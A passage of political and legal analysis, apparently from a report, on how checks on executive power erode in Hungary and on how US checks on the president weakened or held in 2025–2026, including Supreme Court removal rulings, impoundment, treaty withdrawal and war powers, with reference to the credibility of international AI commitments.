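A foreign government could easily mistake the repair of Hungary's checks for a fresh round of aggrandizement, or mistake aggrandizement for repair. D-Hub, a network of pro-democracy campaigners, reports in *Breaking the Spell* (2026) that within a hundred days Tisza had begun reshaping the presidency, the Constitutional Court, the judiciary and the media, "not always without controversy". D-Hub asks how much latitude democrats should give a party that uses the same kind of majority Orbán used, and whether Tisza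 will change electoral rules that now favour it.

The election is weak evidence that voters punish leaders for weakening checks. According to *Breaking the Spell*, Magyar focused on bread-and-butter issues, so nobody can say how many of his voters cared about the Constitutional Court.

### How judges can give power away

Orbán was able to add judges to Hungary's Constitutional Court and shrink its powers, but most leaders need approval from judges they did not choose. In *Executive Absolutism*, Howell, Shepsle and Wolton (2020) model that situation mathematically and conclude that the leader still eventually prevails.

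In the model, a politician's authority over an area of policy ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (complete control). The politician starts at 0 and can claim more in each period. If the court upholds a claim, the new level becomes permanent because judges follow precedent. If the court rejects a claim, authority stays at its existing level forever. The court normally prefers the politician to have a limited amount of authority, $\kappa$, but an emergency of size $\theta$ raises the preferred amount to $\kappa + \theta$ for that period.

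A court that can permanently reject a politician's claims to new authority turns out to be a weak check. The judges know that a war or an epidemic may come in which they would want the executive to do more, and rejecting a claim would rule that out forever. Upholding a small enough claim does almost no harm today, so there is always some increase they will approve, even in the calmest times. A politician who understands this never asks for more than the judges will accept, and over time the executive's authority approaches its maximum.

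Large emergencies speed this up. Let $a$ be the authority the politician already has, and $\beta$ the weight that the court gives to the next period compared with this one. The court upholds a claim to complete control if

$$\theta \geq \frac{\frac{1+a}{2} - \kappa}{1-\beta}.$$

Suppose the court wants the politician to have power of 0.3, on a scale where 1 is complete control, and the politician already has 0.4. If the court gives the next period half the weight of this one, it will grant complete control in an emergency of severity 0.8 or more. If the grant lasted only one period, a severity of 0.4 would be enough, so the judges do take its permanence into account. But after the emergency ends, the politician still has complete control, even though the court would again prefer 0.3.

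The three authors tested whether the result depends on their strictest assumptions. Elections restrain the politician only if incumbents are quite likely to lose, since a politician who expects to stay in office has little reason to fear what a successor will do with the new powers. In another version, a court's rejection rules out only claims at least as large as the one it struck down. The court still always approves some increase, but the authors can then show that the politician ends up with everything only if the politician is very patient or very impatient.

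Other assumptions matter more. In the model, judges never reverse a ruling or limit one to the emergency that produced it. Real judges do both, though Howell and colleagues argue that American courts hardly ever take back authority they have granted to presidents. The result also requires that emergencies can be severe enough for the court to want the executive to have complete control. If they cannot, the executive's authority is guaranteed to rise only to some level short of that. The model leaves out the legislature, the press and public opinion. On the other hand, it assumes that the politician always obeys the court, which Poland's government did not.

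The model fits gradual growth of power through litigation better than it fits Hungary, where parliament openly overrode the judges. One of its minor results may still describe the Hungarian judges of 2010. In the model, judges who expect replacements friendlier to the government become stricter while they can, because they foresee how much the newcomers will concede.

The model is also relevant to a race for a decisive AI lead, because the court in it grants more authority in each period when times are more volatile. Many judges would probably regard a race for decisive superiority over a nuclear rival as an emergency, so they might defer most in the years when a promise of restraint would soon have to be kept.

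### Why voters may not stop it

Even if judges indulge a leader, voters could remove that leader. Luo and Przeworski (2019) ask in *Democracy and Its Vulnerabilities* why people who stand to lose from backsliding do not react in time. They assume voters care only about getting leaders whose policies they like, and so value democracy as a means of replacing a disappointing leader with a better one.

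In each period, the incumbent can take a step that raises the chance of staying in office after losing the voters' support. Grillo, Luo and colleagues explain that the challenger may be exactly what voters want or an extremist from the other side. If the challenger is an extremist, voting out the incumbent means accepting worse policies now to keep the ability to choose someone better later.

Luo and Przeworski describe two ways backsliding can happen. In the first, which they call "populism", voters like the incumbent so much that they see little value in being able to replace him, and they knowingly let him entrench himself. In the second, "polarization", voters dislike the incumbent so much that they will oppose him whoever the challenger is. He can stay in office only by tilting the rules, so he has nothing to lose by trying. Democracy is safe only between these extremes, when voters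 find the opposing politicians neither very attractive nor very unattractive.

This model may understate the problem because nobody in it is deceived, while in practice media control and small legalistic steps hide much of the damage from voters. It may also overstate the problem, since many people say they value democracy for its own sake.

Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik (2020) tested how much that attachment affects people's votes in *Democracy in America?*. In August and September 2018, 1,691 Americans each made sixteen choices between two fictional candidates for a state legislature. The candidates' party, policies, age, profession and other traits varied at random. In some pairs, one candidate also held an undemocratic position, for example that a governor should rule by executive order if legislators from the other party would not cooperate, or should ignore rulings by judges the other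 party had appointed.

In a US survey experiment, an undemocratic position cut a candidate's share of the vote from 50 percent to 38.3 percent, a loss of 11.7 points. The loss was 3.5 points when the analysis included only the combinations of party and policy that usually occur in real elections. Only 13.1 percent of respondents would desert their own party's candidate over an undemocratic position if that meant voting for the other party. Both Republicans and Democrats punished the other side's candidates more than their own. Voters who saw little difference between the candidates' policies punished undemocratic behaviour about four times as much as those who strongly preferred one candidate.

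Among undemocratic positions, respondents penalised candidates most for threatening the free press or the rule of law, and least for restricting rallies or favouring executive aggrandizement. They penalised adultery and unpaid taxes more than any of these.

These candidates were imaginary, and people may behave differently in a real election. But a 2017 election in Montana produced a similar result. The day before the vote for the state's seat in the House of Representatives, a candidate assaulted a journalist. Many people had already voted by post, so Graham and Svolik could compare the votes cast before and after the assault. They found that voters crossed party lines to oppose him only in politically moderate precincts.

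Losing 3.5 points would still turn an even race into a 46.5 to 53.5 defeat, so voters are a real check on a leader in a closely divided country but hardly any check on a leader with a comfortable lead. Voters in the experiment judge one act at a time, and a leader who proceeds slowly never presents them with the whole programme.

### Which checks fall first

In Hungary and Poland, the governing party targeted the constitutional court, public broadcasting or its regulator, and the prosecutors within about eighteen months of taking office. Hungary's officials lost their protection from dismissal just as early. Elections lasted longest as a check on the government. The opposition won national elections in Poland in 2023 and Hungary in 2026. In Turkey, the opposition won control of Istanbul and Ankara in 2019, but in 2025 the authorities jailed Istanbul's mayor, President Erdoğan's strongest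 rival.

The legislature hardly appears in this list because a leader with a majority seldom needs to capture it. Haggard names the ruler's control of the legislature as one of the three main causes of backsliding. Members of the leader's own party could still object, but Grillo and colleagues describe a model in which these members tolerate a popular leader's abuses because they would lose the next election if they removed him.

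Leaders first remove the people who threaten their hold on power at home. Foreigners lose protection to the extent that they relied on the same people. The capture of a constitutional court does a rival power little direct harm, since the rival could rarely have sued there anyway. The removal of officials who might refuse to carry out a secret operation harms it far more. Leaders remove those officials early, along with the prosecutors and journalists who might have exposed the operation. A legislative majority loyal to the leader is also unlikely to cut off the operation's funding.

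Allies have somewhat better prospects. Orbán's government imposed special taxes on banks, retailers and telecommunications companies, sectors where foreign owners were strong. But it kept courting German carmakers, which brought jobs and exports, and BMW chose Hungary for a new factory in 2018. A promise to share computing capacity with an ally might likewise survive as long as the leader gained from keeping it, but the ally would then be relying on the leader's interests instead of domestic checks.

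## Which checks on the US president have weakened or held since 2025?

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 with narrow Republican majorities in both houses of Congress, far short of the two-thirds that let Viktor Orbán rewrite Hungary's constitution. But he did not need to add seats to the Supreme Court, because Republican presidents had appointed six of its nine justices, including three he had chosen himself. Congress has seldom opposed him, so most disputes about his power have gone to judges, who have ruled for him on some checks and against him on others.

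### The heads of independent agencies

Congress designed dozens of agencies to be partly independent of the president. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices and has a part in AI policy, is typical. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. Under the 1914 law that created it, a president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He did not accuse them of any of these faults, but told them that their service did not fit his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued over her dismissal.

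Her case raised the question of whether Congress may protect such officials from dismissal. The lower courts sided with her because the justices had unanimously upheld that protection in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), which concerned the same agency and the same law. On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court overruled that decision 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, started from Article II of the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to one president and tells him to see that the laws are faithfully executed. Roberts reasoned that the president needs subordinates to execute the laws, has to answer for how they use his power, and can do that only if he is free to dismiss them. Roberts found support in the debates of 1789, when the first Congress created the first departments and treated the power to remove their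 heads as the president's own. He also relied on *Myers v. United States* (1926), which struck down a law requiring the Senate's consent before a president could dismiss a postmaster.

The justices had avoided that result in 1935 by saying that the FTC had no executive power and merely assisted Congress and the courts. Roberts replied that the FTC now enforces about eighty statutes, writes binding rules, judges cases in-house and sues companies, sometimes for billions of dollars. He also doubted that independence had ever kept agencies free of politics, arguing that officials who do not answer to the president tend to become more obedient to Congress.

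Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in a dissent that Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson joined, pointed out that the Constitution does not mention removal. She argued that the Congress of 1789 decided only that a president could dismiss department heads when the law was silent, and never considered whether a law could limit him. Roberts answered that if the power comes from the Constitution, Congress cannot limit it, so there was nothing further to consider. Sotomayor also noted that Congress had been creating independent commissions since 1887, and that Roberts had suggested in 2020 that it could rescue an agency with a single director protected from removal by turning it into a commission. The majority gave long practice little weight, as the Court had in 1983 when it struck down a form of congressional veto that lawmakers had written into statutes nearly 300 times.

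The historical evidence seems too limited to settle the question for either side, because the members of Congress who argued in 1789 were thinking about department secretaries, and agencies like the FTC came about a century later.

The ruling formally covers only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions at will. Trump had already dismissed dozens of members, and people from at least eight agencies had sued. By the time of the ruling, the FTC had two commissioners, both Republicans. A regulator with legal powers of its own might once have withheld a licence from a government that was breaking a promise about AI, but its members could now do so only until the president replaced them.

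Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, explained that Congress will struggle to respond because the president can veto any bill that takes back the powers it gave these agencies. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, whereas simple majorities of 218 and 51 were enough to grant the powers. Adding a legislature to Howell, Shepsle and Wolton's model might therefore restrain the politician in it less than one would expect.

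The Senate can still refuse to confirm the president's nominees, which requires no new law. Some agencies cannot act without a quorum, so the Senate could halt them by refusing to confirm new members. That would stop a president from using such an agency against his opponents, but it would also stop the agency from acting against anyone else.

### The Federal Reserve

On the same day the justices refused to let Trump remove Lisa Cook from the board of the Federal Reserve, the central bank. Its governors serve fourteen-year terms, and a president may remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 the head of the federal housing finance agency accused Cook of committing mortgage fraud in 2021, before she joined the board. She denies it. Trump dismissed her within days, the first time in the bank's 111 years that a president had tried to remove a governor. A district judge ordered that she stay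 in office during her lawsuit, and the administration asked the Supreme Court to suspend the order.

In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five U.S. Supreme Court justices refused to let Trump remove Lisa Cook as a Federal Reserve governor. Roberts and Brett Kavanaugh joined the three justices who had dissented in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The administration had argued that no court may review a president's view of what counts as cause, and that if a court may, the bar is very low. Roberts rejected both claims. He wrote that the reason must show that the governor is unfit for the post, which depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the work. Wanting someone more congenial is not cause. Roberts decided the case on the narrower ground that Cook was entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so, and that Trump had given her none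 of these.

Roberts justified treating the Fed differently by pointing to its predecessors. Congress chartered national banks in 1791 and 1816, and presidents controlled neither. The president could appoint and remove only five of the second bank's twenty-five directors. The American government had printed so much money to fight the Revolutionary War that its currency was nearly worthless, and according to Roberts, Congress saw that it had to "tie its own hands". Alexander Hamilton, who proposed the 1791 bank, thought that even a suspicion of political manipulation would undermine its credit.

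This is the theory of credible commitment in a judicial opinion, but it does not explain where the Court drew its line. Sotomayor asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should escape the general rule, and how closely the Fed must resemble its predecessors to keep its protection. Her objection has force, because other agencies' work also depends on outsiders trusting them. The Fed is exempt because of its history. If Congress created a body to hold the United States to an AI agreement, it would need credibility just as much but have no eighteenth-century forerunner, so the rule in Slaughter's case would probably apply to it.

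The vote makes the Fed's legal position look weaker than it is. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, only Clarence Thomas among the four dissenters would have struck down the Fed's protection. Amy Coney Barrett and Samuel Alito, whose dissent Gorsuch joined, objected mainly that the Court had decided too much too early. Kavanaugh wrote that anyone who wants to end the protection must persuade Congress to do it (Bomboy 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*).

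Cook's position is less secure. Roberts noted that Trump could try again if he followed the proper procedure, and Fortune (2026) reported in August that the administration was doing so. In October Trump set up a committee of inquiry to advise him on whether there was cause to fire her. He has long accused the Fed of refusing, for political reasons, to cut interest rates, and in September it raised them, according to The Straits Times' *Trump renews bid to fire Fed's Cook with fresh White House inquiry*. The committee's three members are his chief economic adviser, his choice for labor secretary, and the official he appointed to run the workplace discrimination agency.

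On 17 November 2026, lawyers for Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook announced that she would not appear at her White House hearing. They called the panel a façade for a decision already made, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). The hearing is set for 14 December, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Fed Governor Lisa Cook refuses White House hearing on Dec. 14* (2026), and officials have threatened to hold it without her. No court has yet decided whether the allegation against her, if true, would be cause to remove her.

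Cook has kept her seat for more than a year since the president tried to remove her, so this check has held. The next attempt will test it harder, because a president can give notice and hold a hearing first. According to Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception* (2026), presidents still have room to dismiss governors if they establish cause more carefully. Judges would then have to decide whether a false statement on a private mortgage makes someone unfit to set interest rates, and they may be less willing to contradict a president on that than on whether he held a hearing.

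### Career officials and inspectors general

Some two million civil servants work below the heads of agencies. Managers can dismiss most of them for poor performance or misconduct, but must give notice and reasons, and the employee can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. On his first day back in office, Trump ordered a new category, Schedule Policy/Career, for career staff whose work influences policy. The government's personnel office issued the final rule in February 2026 and estimated that it would cover about 50,000 posts. People in these posts lose the right to appeal, and managers can dismiss them more or less at will.

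The administration argues that such staff can obstruct a programme that voters chose, and that managers find it too hard to remove poor performers. The rule forbids dismissing anyone for the party they support. But agencies enforce this ban themselves, so an official who thinks her boss dismissed her for her politics has to complain to the agency that dismissed her.

Unions have challenged the rule in court, and its reach also depends on how judges interpret the FTC ruling. Roberts did not say whether a president may directly dismiss lower officials whom agency heads appoint, or whether Congress may still protect them. The Congressional Research Service notes that civil service protections rest largely on nineteenth-century opinions that the ruling may have unsettled. Even officials who keep their right of appeal may find it less useful, because the president can probably now dismiss members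 of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears those appeals. Both the officials and the board would then depend on the president, so the two checks are likely to fail together.

Inspectors general investigate waste and illegality inside federal departments and report to Congress. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about seventeen of them by email, including those at the Defense and State Departments. He gave Congress neither the thirty days' notice nor the reasons that the law requires. Eight of them sued. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that Trump had broken the law but would not reinstate them, because he could give the notice and dismiss them again a month later.

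The contrast with Cook shows how much an official's protection from removal depends on what the law requires. The law requires only a delay before an inspector general is removed, while removing a Fed governor also requires a good reason. For foreign governments, losing inspectors general may matter more than losing trade commissioners, because an inspector general at the Defense Department is one of the few people who could learn of a secret operation that broke a US commitment and would have a duty to tell Congress.

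Officials may refuse a president's order even when he can dismiss them. In October 1973 Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate burglary. The attorney general resigned, his deputy refused, and the third in line carried out the order. The refusals delayed the dismissal by only a few hours, but they caused such an outcry that Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor, and he resigned within a year. The effect of the refusals depended on newspapers, voters and a Congress that the other party controlled.

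### The case for presidential control

These disputes rest on unitary executive theory, the view that the US Constitution gives the president control of everyone who exercises executive power. Its defenders argue for it on democratic as well as legal grounds. Voters elect the president but not trade commissioners. If commissioners ruin an industry or ignore a fraud, voters can punish the president, but defenders say that is fair and useful only if he could have stopped them.

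Caruso (2026), writing for a legal group that backed the outcome, argues in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter* that the old rule on removal produced officials who could set policy, bring cases and judge them "with no meaningful check on their power". On this account, the independent agencies were themselves unchecked, and the Court has put them under the president, the only check that voters control.

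Defenders of the ruling object to cases like that of William Humphrey, whose estate brought the 1935 case. Herbert Hoover had appointed him to the FTC, which Humphrey had called a "bureaucracy gone insane". When Franklin Roosevelt dismissed him in 1933, after winning an election on a very different programme, Humphrey had five years of his term left, longer than Roosevelt's own term. The ruling also helps presidents of either party, as Smith (2026) emphasises in *Trump v. Slaughter*, since a Democratic president could dismiss Trump's commissioners as easily as Trump dismissed Biden's. That distinguishes it from most of the Hungarian measures, such as the nine-year terms for Orbán's appointees.

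The theory covers who controls executive power but not how much of it there should be. Gorsuch wants the Court to follow up the ruling by returning lawmaking to Congress and the judging of disputes to the courts, leaving the president in full command of a smaller government. Roberts ended his opinion by listing cases in which the Court had stopped presidents, such as when Truman seized the steel mills and Nixon tried to withhold his tapes.

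Critics answer that the smaller government does not exist. They say Congress gave the agencies great power because it thought presidents would not control them, and the president now has all of it. WTTW News' *Supreme Court Says Fed's Cook Can Keep Her Job for Now* (2026) quotes Sotomayor's remark in the courtroom that six justices, "not the people or the Constitution", had given him this power. The legal scholar Gillian Metzger told the ABA Journal that some of the majority's language is broad enough to give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees. Critics also repeat the justices' point from 1935 that people who keep their jobs only as long as they please someone cannot be expected to resist that person.

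The accountability argument is strongest for decisions that voters notice and can trace to the president before he next runs for election. Secret decisions do not meet that condition, and neither do decisions in a second term, since the Constitution bars a president from seeking a third. Defenders of the ruling mostly argue that Congress had no right to create checks of this kind, not that the agencies were useless as checks. They may be right about the Constitution, but the check has largely gone, and that is what matters to a foreign government deciding whether to trust an American promise.

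Presidential control also lets policy change more sharply when the presidency changes hands, which worsens the type-shift problem even if every president acts lawfully.

### Money that Congress has voted

The dispute over federal spending is about impoundment, a president's refusal to spend money that Congress has appropriated. Nixon did this on a large scale, and Congress responded in 1974 with the Impoundment Control Act. Under the act, a president who wants to cancel spending must ask Congress. He may withhold the money for 45 days of congressional session while Congress considers the request, and must release it if Congress does not agree.

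Trump used this procedure in the normal way in the summer of 2025, when Congress agreed to cancel about $9 billion, mostly for foreign aid. At the end of August, he asked it to cancel another $4.9 billion in foreign aid. With the money on hold for 45 days, much of it would lapse when the government's financial year ended on 30 September, even if Congress did not agree to the cut. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress, considers this tactic, known as a pocket rescission, illegal.

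Aid groups sued, and a district judge ordered the administration to spend the money. On 26 September 2025 the Supreme Court suspended that order as it applied to about $4 billion, with three justices dissenting. The majority thought the Impoundment Control Act of 1974 probably bars private groups from suing to enforce it. The Supreme Court's ruling was provisional and did not settle whether pocket rescissions are lawful, but the money lapsed four days later.

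The head of the Government Accountability Office can sue on Congress's behalf when the president unlawfully withholds money. Before 2025 the office had used this power once, in 1975. Between May and August 2025 it instead issued findings that the administration had unlawfully withheld money for electric-vehicle chargers, libraries and museums, preschools for poor children, and medical research. The findings are not binding, and the White House budget office disputes them.

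The administration's defenders argue that an appropriation sets a ceiling on spending and does not oblige the president to reach it. They cite Thomas Jefferson, who left money for gunboats unspent in 1803 because the need had passed. But delaying an unneeded purchase is very different from refusing to fund programmes because the president dislikes them. In 1975 the Supreme Court also ruled unanimously that Nixon's administration could not withhold money for sewage works that Congress had told it to distribute. That ruling depended on the wording of one statute, so the constitutional question is still open.

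Cox argues that Parliament's control over spending made the English Crown a trustworthy borrower. An American president who can let money lapse has escaped a good part of that kind of control. The president cut foreign aid first, and succeeded in withholding it from recipients who have no vote in the United States and few political allies there. A promise to share the benefits of AI with foreigners through yearly payments would have the same weakness.

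### What judges can do, and how fast

Before Trump's second term began, the Supreme Court had reduced presidents' risk of criminal prosecution. In *Trump v. United States* (July 2024), it held by six votes to three that former presidents have absolute immunity for their use of powers that the Constitution gives to the president alone, such as pardoning people and dismissing executive officers. They have at least presumptive immunity for other official acts and none for private ones. Their motives cannot be used to decide which acts are official.

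Justice Sotomayor, dissenting in Trump v. United States (2024), wrote that a president who ordered commandos to assassinate a rival would now be immune. Chief Justice Roberts thought such fears were overblown and worried more about presidents too frightened of prosecution to act. Congress can still impeach a president, and officials who carry out an illegal order don't share the president's immunity, though he can pardon them for federal crimes. Breaking a promise to another country is rarely a crime, so the ruling matters to other countries mainly because it makes a president bolder in general.

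In *Trump v. CASA* (June 2025), the Supreme Court limited judges' power to block a policy for the whole country. Several district judges had done so after Trump ordered officials to stop recognising the citizenship of children born in the United States to parents who were there unlawfully or temporarily. By six votes to three, the Court held that orders covering everyone, rather than only the people who sued, probably exceed the power that Congress gave the courts in 1789. Barrett's majority opinion left other routes open, including class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Within two weeks, a judge in New Hampshire had used a class action to block the same policy for all the children it affected. Judges can therefore still block a policy nationwide, but the process is slower and requires a group that a judge will accept as a class. Such a group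 is harder to assemble when a policy harms people in different ways or in secret.

The president's clearest defeat was over trade. In early 2025 he declared emergencies and imposed tariffs on imports from nearly every country under a 1977 law that lets presidents "regulate" imports in an emergency but does not mention tariffs. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the law does not allow tariffs. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett joined the three justices appointed by Democratic presidents.

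The administration stopped collecting these tariffs, but on the day of the ruling Trump announced a new 10 percent tariff under another law, which limits such measures to 150 days unless Congress extends them. This resembles the version of Howell and colleagues' model in which a politician can come back with a smaller claim. The ruling is still good evidence against their bleaker conclusion, since judges refused a president during a declared emergency. But it came about ten months after Trump imposed the broadest tariffs in April 2025, and importers had paid well over $100 billion by then. The government can refund tariffs, but a ruling that came ten months after an attack on a rival's nuclear command network could not undo the attack.

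Court rulings are also effective only if the government obeys them. In March 2025 Judge James Boasberg ordered the administration to turn around planes carrying Venezuelan migrants to a prison in El Salvador, but the planes continued. He later found probable cause to hold officials in contempt, and appeals judges disagreed for months about whether his inquiry could continue. In April 2025 the Supreme Court told the government to facilitate the return of Kilmar Abrego Garcia, whom it had mistakenly deported to El Salvador. He was returned eight weeks later to face criminal charges.

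*The Washington Post* examined 165 lawsuits in which judges had ruled against the administration by July 2025. It found that the administration was accused of defying or frustrating the courts in 57 of them, about one in three. These accusations are not proof, and some of the disputes were about what an order meant, but the share is still high for a government that says it obeys the courts.

The administration has complied better with the Supreme Court than with lower courts. Officials ended the emergency tariffs, Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook still votes on interest rates, and the committee investigating her is an attempt to meet the justices' conditions. Poland's government, by contrast, refused to publish a ruling of its constitutional court. In the US, the greater risk is that the government will evade lower courts, or delay until their rulings no longer matter, in cases that never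 reach the justices.

### Where each check stands

The table shows where each check stands as of November 2026, as far as rulings and official actions have settled it. "Weakened" means the check constrains a president less than it did at the start of 2024, before the immunity ruling.

| Check | Ruling or event | Practical effect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent commissions | *Trump v. Slaughter*, June 2026, 6–3 | President can dismiss FTC members, and probably those of dozens of similar bodies, at will | Weakened |
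| Federal Reserve | *Trump v. Cook*, June 2026, 5–4 | Governors need notice, a chance to respond and a serious cause; a new attempt to remove Cook is under way | Held |
| Career policy staff | Personnel rule, February 2026 | Tens of thousands of posts could lose protection from dismissal; legal limits are in dispute | Unsettled |
| Inspectors general | Dismissals, January 2025; district court ruling, September 2025 | Judge found the dismissals unlawful but reinstated nobody | Weakened |
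| Congress's control of spending | Pocket rescission, August 2025; Supreme Court order, September 2025, three dissents | Money lapsed without a vote in Congress; private groups probably cannot sue under the 1974 Act | Weakened |
| Criminal liability of presidents | *Trump v. United States*, July 2024, 6–3 | Immunity for core powers, and presumptive immunity for other official acts | Weakened |
| Nationwide court orders | *Trump v. CASA*, June 2025, 6–3 | Judges can usually protect only those who sue; class actions fill part of the gap | Weakened |
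| Judicial limits on emergency powers | *Learning Resources v. Trump*, February 2026, 6–3 | Emergency tariffs ended, after about ten months | Held |
| Obedience to court orders | Disputes in the lower courts since 2025 | Compliance with the Supreme Court in major cases, frequent accusations of evasion below it | Unsettled |

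## Can a US president go to war or leave an agreement alone?

A president can usually take the United States out of an international agreement or start a military operation without asking Congress. Presidents of both parties built up this freedom over decades, so Trump already had most of it when he returned to office in 2025. Since then he has used it on a larger scale, and he has continued a war after both houses of Congress voted to end it.

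### Four ways to make a promise

The Constitution describes only one kind of international agreement, the treaty, which the president can make under Article II if two-thirds of the senators present consent. Presidents and Congress have since developed three others, and an American promise about AI could take any of these forms.

| Form | Who must approve it | Who can end it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
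| Article II treaty | The president and two-thirds of the senators present | In practice the president, after any notice the treaty requires; lawyers dispute whether Congress can stop him | North Atlantic Treaty, 1949 |
| Congressional-executive agreement | The president and a majority of each house, in a law passed before or after signing | The president can probably notify the other countries, but only Congress can repeal the law | US–Mexico–Canada trade agreement, 2020 |
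| Sole executive agreement | The president alone, using powers the Constitution gives the office | The president alone | Paris agreement ending the US war in Vietnam, 1973 |
| Non-binding political commitment | The president or another official | The president, at any time, without breaking international law | Iran nuclear deal, 2015 |

A treaty is the most solemn form of international agreement, but a statute may protect a promise better at home. Suppose the United States promised its allies a share of its computing capacity, and Congress wrote that share into a law. If a later president declared the agreement over, officials would still have to deliver the capacity until Congress repealed the law. A treaty is also federal law, but American judges enforce one directly only if they think it was meant to work without further legislation. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court refused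 for this reason to enforce a treaty duty to obey the International Court of Justice.

A promise not to attack a rival gives Congress less to write into law, because it requires no licences or payments. Governments often make such promises in non-binding form. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in statements that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The law professors Curtis Bradley, Jack Goldsmith and Oona Hathaway collected more than three thousand non-binding agreements for *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (2023). They found that the executive branch had no central record of them and had not systematically reported them to Congress or the public. In December 2022 Congress passed a law that requires reports on the most significant agreements but exempts those that the armed forces, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies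 make under their own authority. That exemption might well cover a promise about the military use of AI.

Governments keep many non-binding promises. For example, bank regulators in most large economies have written the Basel standards on bank capital into their own rules, because each country gains when the others do the same. That motive would be weaker for a state with a decisive AI lead.

### Leaving a treaty

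The Constitution sets no procedure for leaving a treaty. In December 1978 Jimmy Carter gave Taiwan a year's notice that he was ending its mutual defence treaty with the United States, as part of recognising the government in Beijing. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, arguing that Carter needed the consent of the Senate or of both houses. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court ordered the lower court to dismiss the case without deciding who was right. Four justices thought the elected branches should settle the question. Justice Lewis Powell thought it was too early for judges to step in, because the Senate had never taken a final vote against Carter's decision.

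Presidents have treated the outcome as permission to withdraw from treaties on their own. George W. Bush left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, and Trump left a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. Defenders of this practice compare it to dismissing a cabinet secretary, whom the Senate has to confirm but the president can remove alone. They also argue that a president may need to leave a treaty quickly if the other side is cheating.

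In December 2019, Congress passed a law requiring the government to tell it 120 days before giving notice that the US would leave the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed surveillance planes over one another's territory. Trump's administration gave the notice in May 2020 without waiting. That September, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions guide the rest of the executive branch, concluded that the law was unconstitutional. It reasoned that the power to carry out treaties belongs to the president and includes the power to use a treaty's exit clause.

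The same reasoning threatens the strongest law of this kind. In December 2023 Congress barred any president from leaving the North Atlantic Treaty, the basis of NATO, without the consent of two-thirds of the senators present or a new act of Congress. It also barred spending money on an unauthorised exit. Marco Rubio, now Trump's secretary of state, was one of the law's two main sponsors.

No court has ruled on the NATO law. Powell's objection in Goldwater's case would not apply, since Congress has now taken a position, but a plaintiff would still need standing to sue. The law also covers only a formal exit. A president could keep the country in NATO while withdrawing its troops from Europe, and the treaty lets each member decide what help to give an ally under attack. A law protecting a promise to share AI capacity would have to specify how much capacity and by when, or a president could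 share very little or delay indefinitely without renouncing the promise.

### Sixty-six withdrawals

On 7 January 2026, after a review he had requested eleven months earlier, Trump ordered the United States out of 66 international bodies, 31 of them belonging to the United Nations. The order, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), cited as legal authority only the president's powers under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States". The American Society of International Law reports that Rubio called the organisations redundant, mismanaged, ineffective or at odds with American interests and sovereignty.

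Many of the bodies are obscure, such as the International Lead and Zinc Study Group, but others matter more here. The Venice Commission advises governments on constitutional law and criticised the court changes in Hungary and Poland. The list also includes the UN climate convention. The Senate approved it in 1992, so the president claimed the power to abandon commitments approved by the Senate as well as those that earlier presidents had made alone. Lawyers disagree about whether a later president could rejoin it without a new Senate vote.

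For UN bodies, the order defines withdrawal as ending participation or funding as far as the law permits. The administration did not ask Congress to approve the list, and Congress does not appear to have passed a law reversing it. A president could veto such a law.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas counted 488 exits from international organisations by all countries since 1914, so a single order covering 66 bodies is large by comparison, though the figures are not strictly comparable because many of the 66 are offices inside the UN or informal forums. Leaving such a body seldom breaks a promise, so the order is better evidence of how easily a president can end American participation than of how readily the country breaks its commitments.

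### The sixty-day limit

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973, over Richard Nixon's veto, after he had bombed Cambodia without congressional approval. The resolution requires a president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities. Unless Congress authorises the operation, he must end it within 60 days. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that he can take 30 more days if he certifies that unavoidable military necessity requires them.

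The 1973 law also let Congress order the troops home sooner by a concurrent resolution, which both houses pass and the president cannot veto. Anderson (2026), in *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran*, explains why most lawyers think this part no longer works. In a 1983 immigration case, the Supreme Court held that Congress can create legal duties only through measures that go to the president for signature or veto. Congress then gave senators a fast route to a vote on a joint resolution, which does go to the president. The president can veto that resolution and continue the war with the support of 34 senators.

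Executive lawyers have also narrowed the law by interpretation. According to Anderson, they hold that a president may use force without Congress if it serves important national interests and its "nature, scope, and duration" do not make it a war in the constitutional sense. They mostly take such a war to mean long, substantial fighting that exposes American troops to serious risk. They defend this view by arguing that presidents have often used force without approval and that Congress has rarely objected.

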